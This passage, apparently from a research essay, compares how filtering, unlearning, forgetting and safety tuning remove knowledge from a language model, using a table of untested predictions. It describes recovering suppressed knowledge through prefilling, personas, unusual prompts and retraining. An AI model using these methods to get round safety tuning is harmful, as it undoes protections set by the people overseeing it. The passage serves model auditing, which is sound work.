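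The table shows what researchers would probably find if each process had affected a model's knowledge of nerve pain. These predictions are based on the stand-in experiments, since nobody has run these tests on testimony.

| Cause | Base model's account | Tuned model, prefilled or given a persona | Probe on the tuned model | Retraining on some details, testing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pretraining | Fluent, but borrowed from other illnesses | The same | Finds pain in general, not this illness | Little recovery |
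| Unlearning | Convincing | Usually fails, but an unusual prompt may work | May find nothing | Most details return |
| Forgetting | Convincing | Good in places, with gaps | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Safety tuning | Convincing | Often close to the base model's | Usually succeeds | Most details return |

Probes are most likely to mislead in cases of unlearning, because they can fail while the information is still in the weights. With forgetting, averages can obscure the loss of particular details, so researchers would have to compare the base and tuned models detail by detail. Some details might return easily, since tuned models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, but those the training has overwritten may not.

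Filtering is the hardest to detect, because comparing a base model with its tuned version can't reveal it. If a filter removed most accounts by survivors of sexual abuse from the training data, both models would be missing the same knowledge, and a researcher might conclude that tuning had preserved everything. Either model could still produce a moving account when prompted, by drawing on news reports, counsellors' websites and novels. To find the gap, someone would have to compare that account with what survivors have written, including the pages the filter removed.
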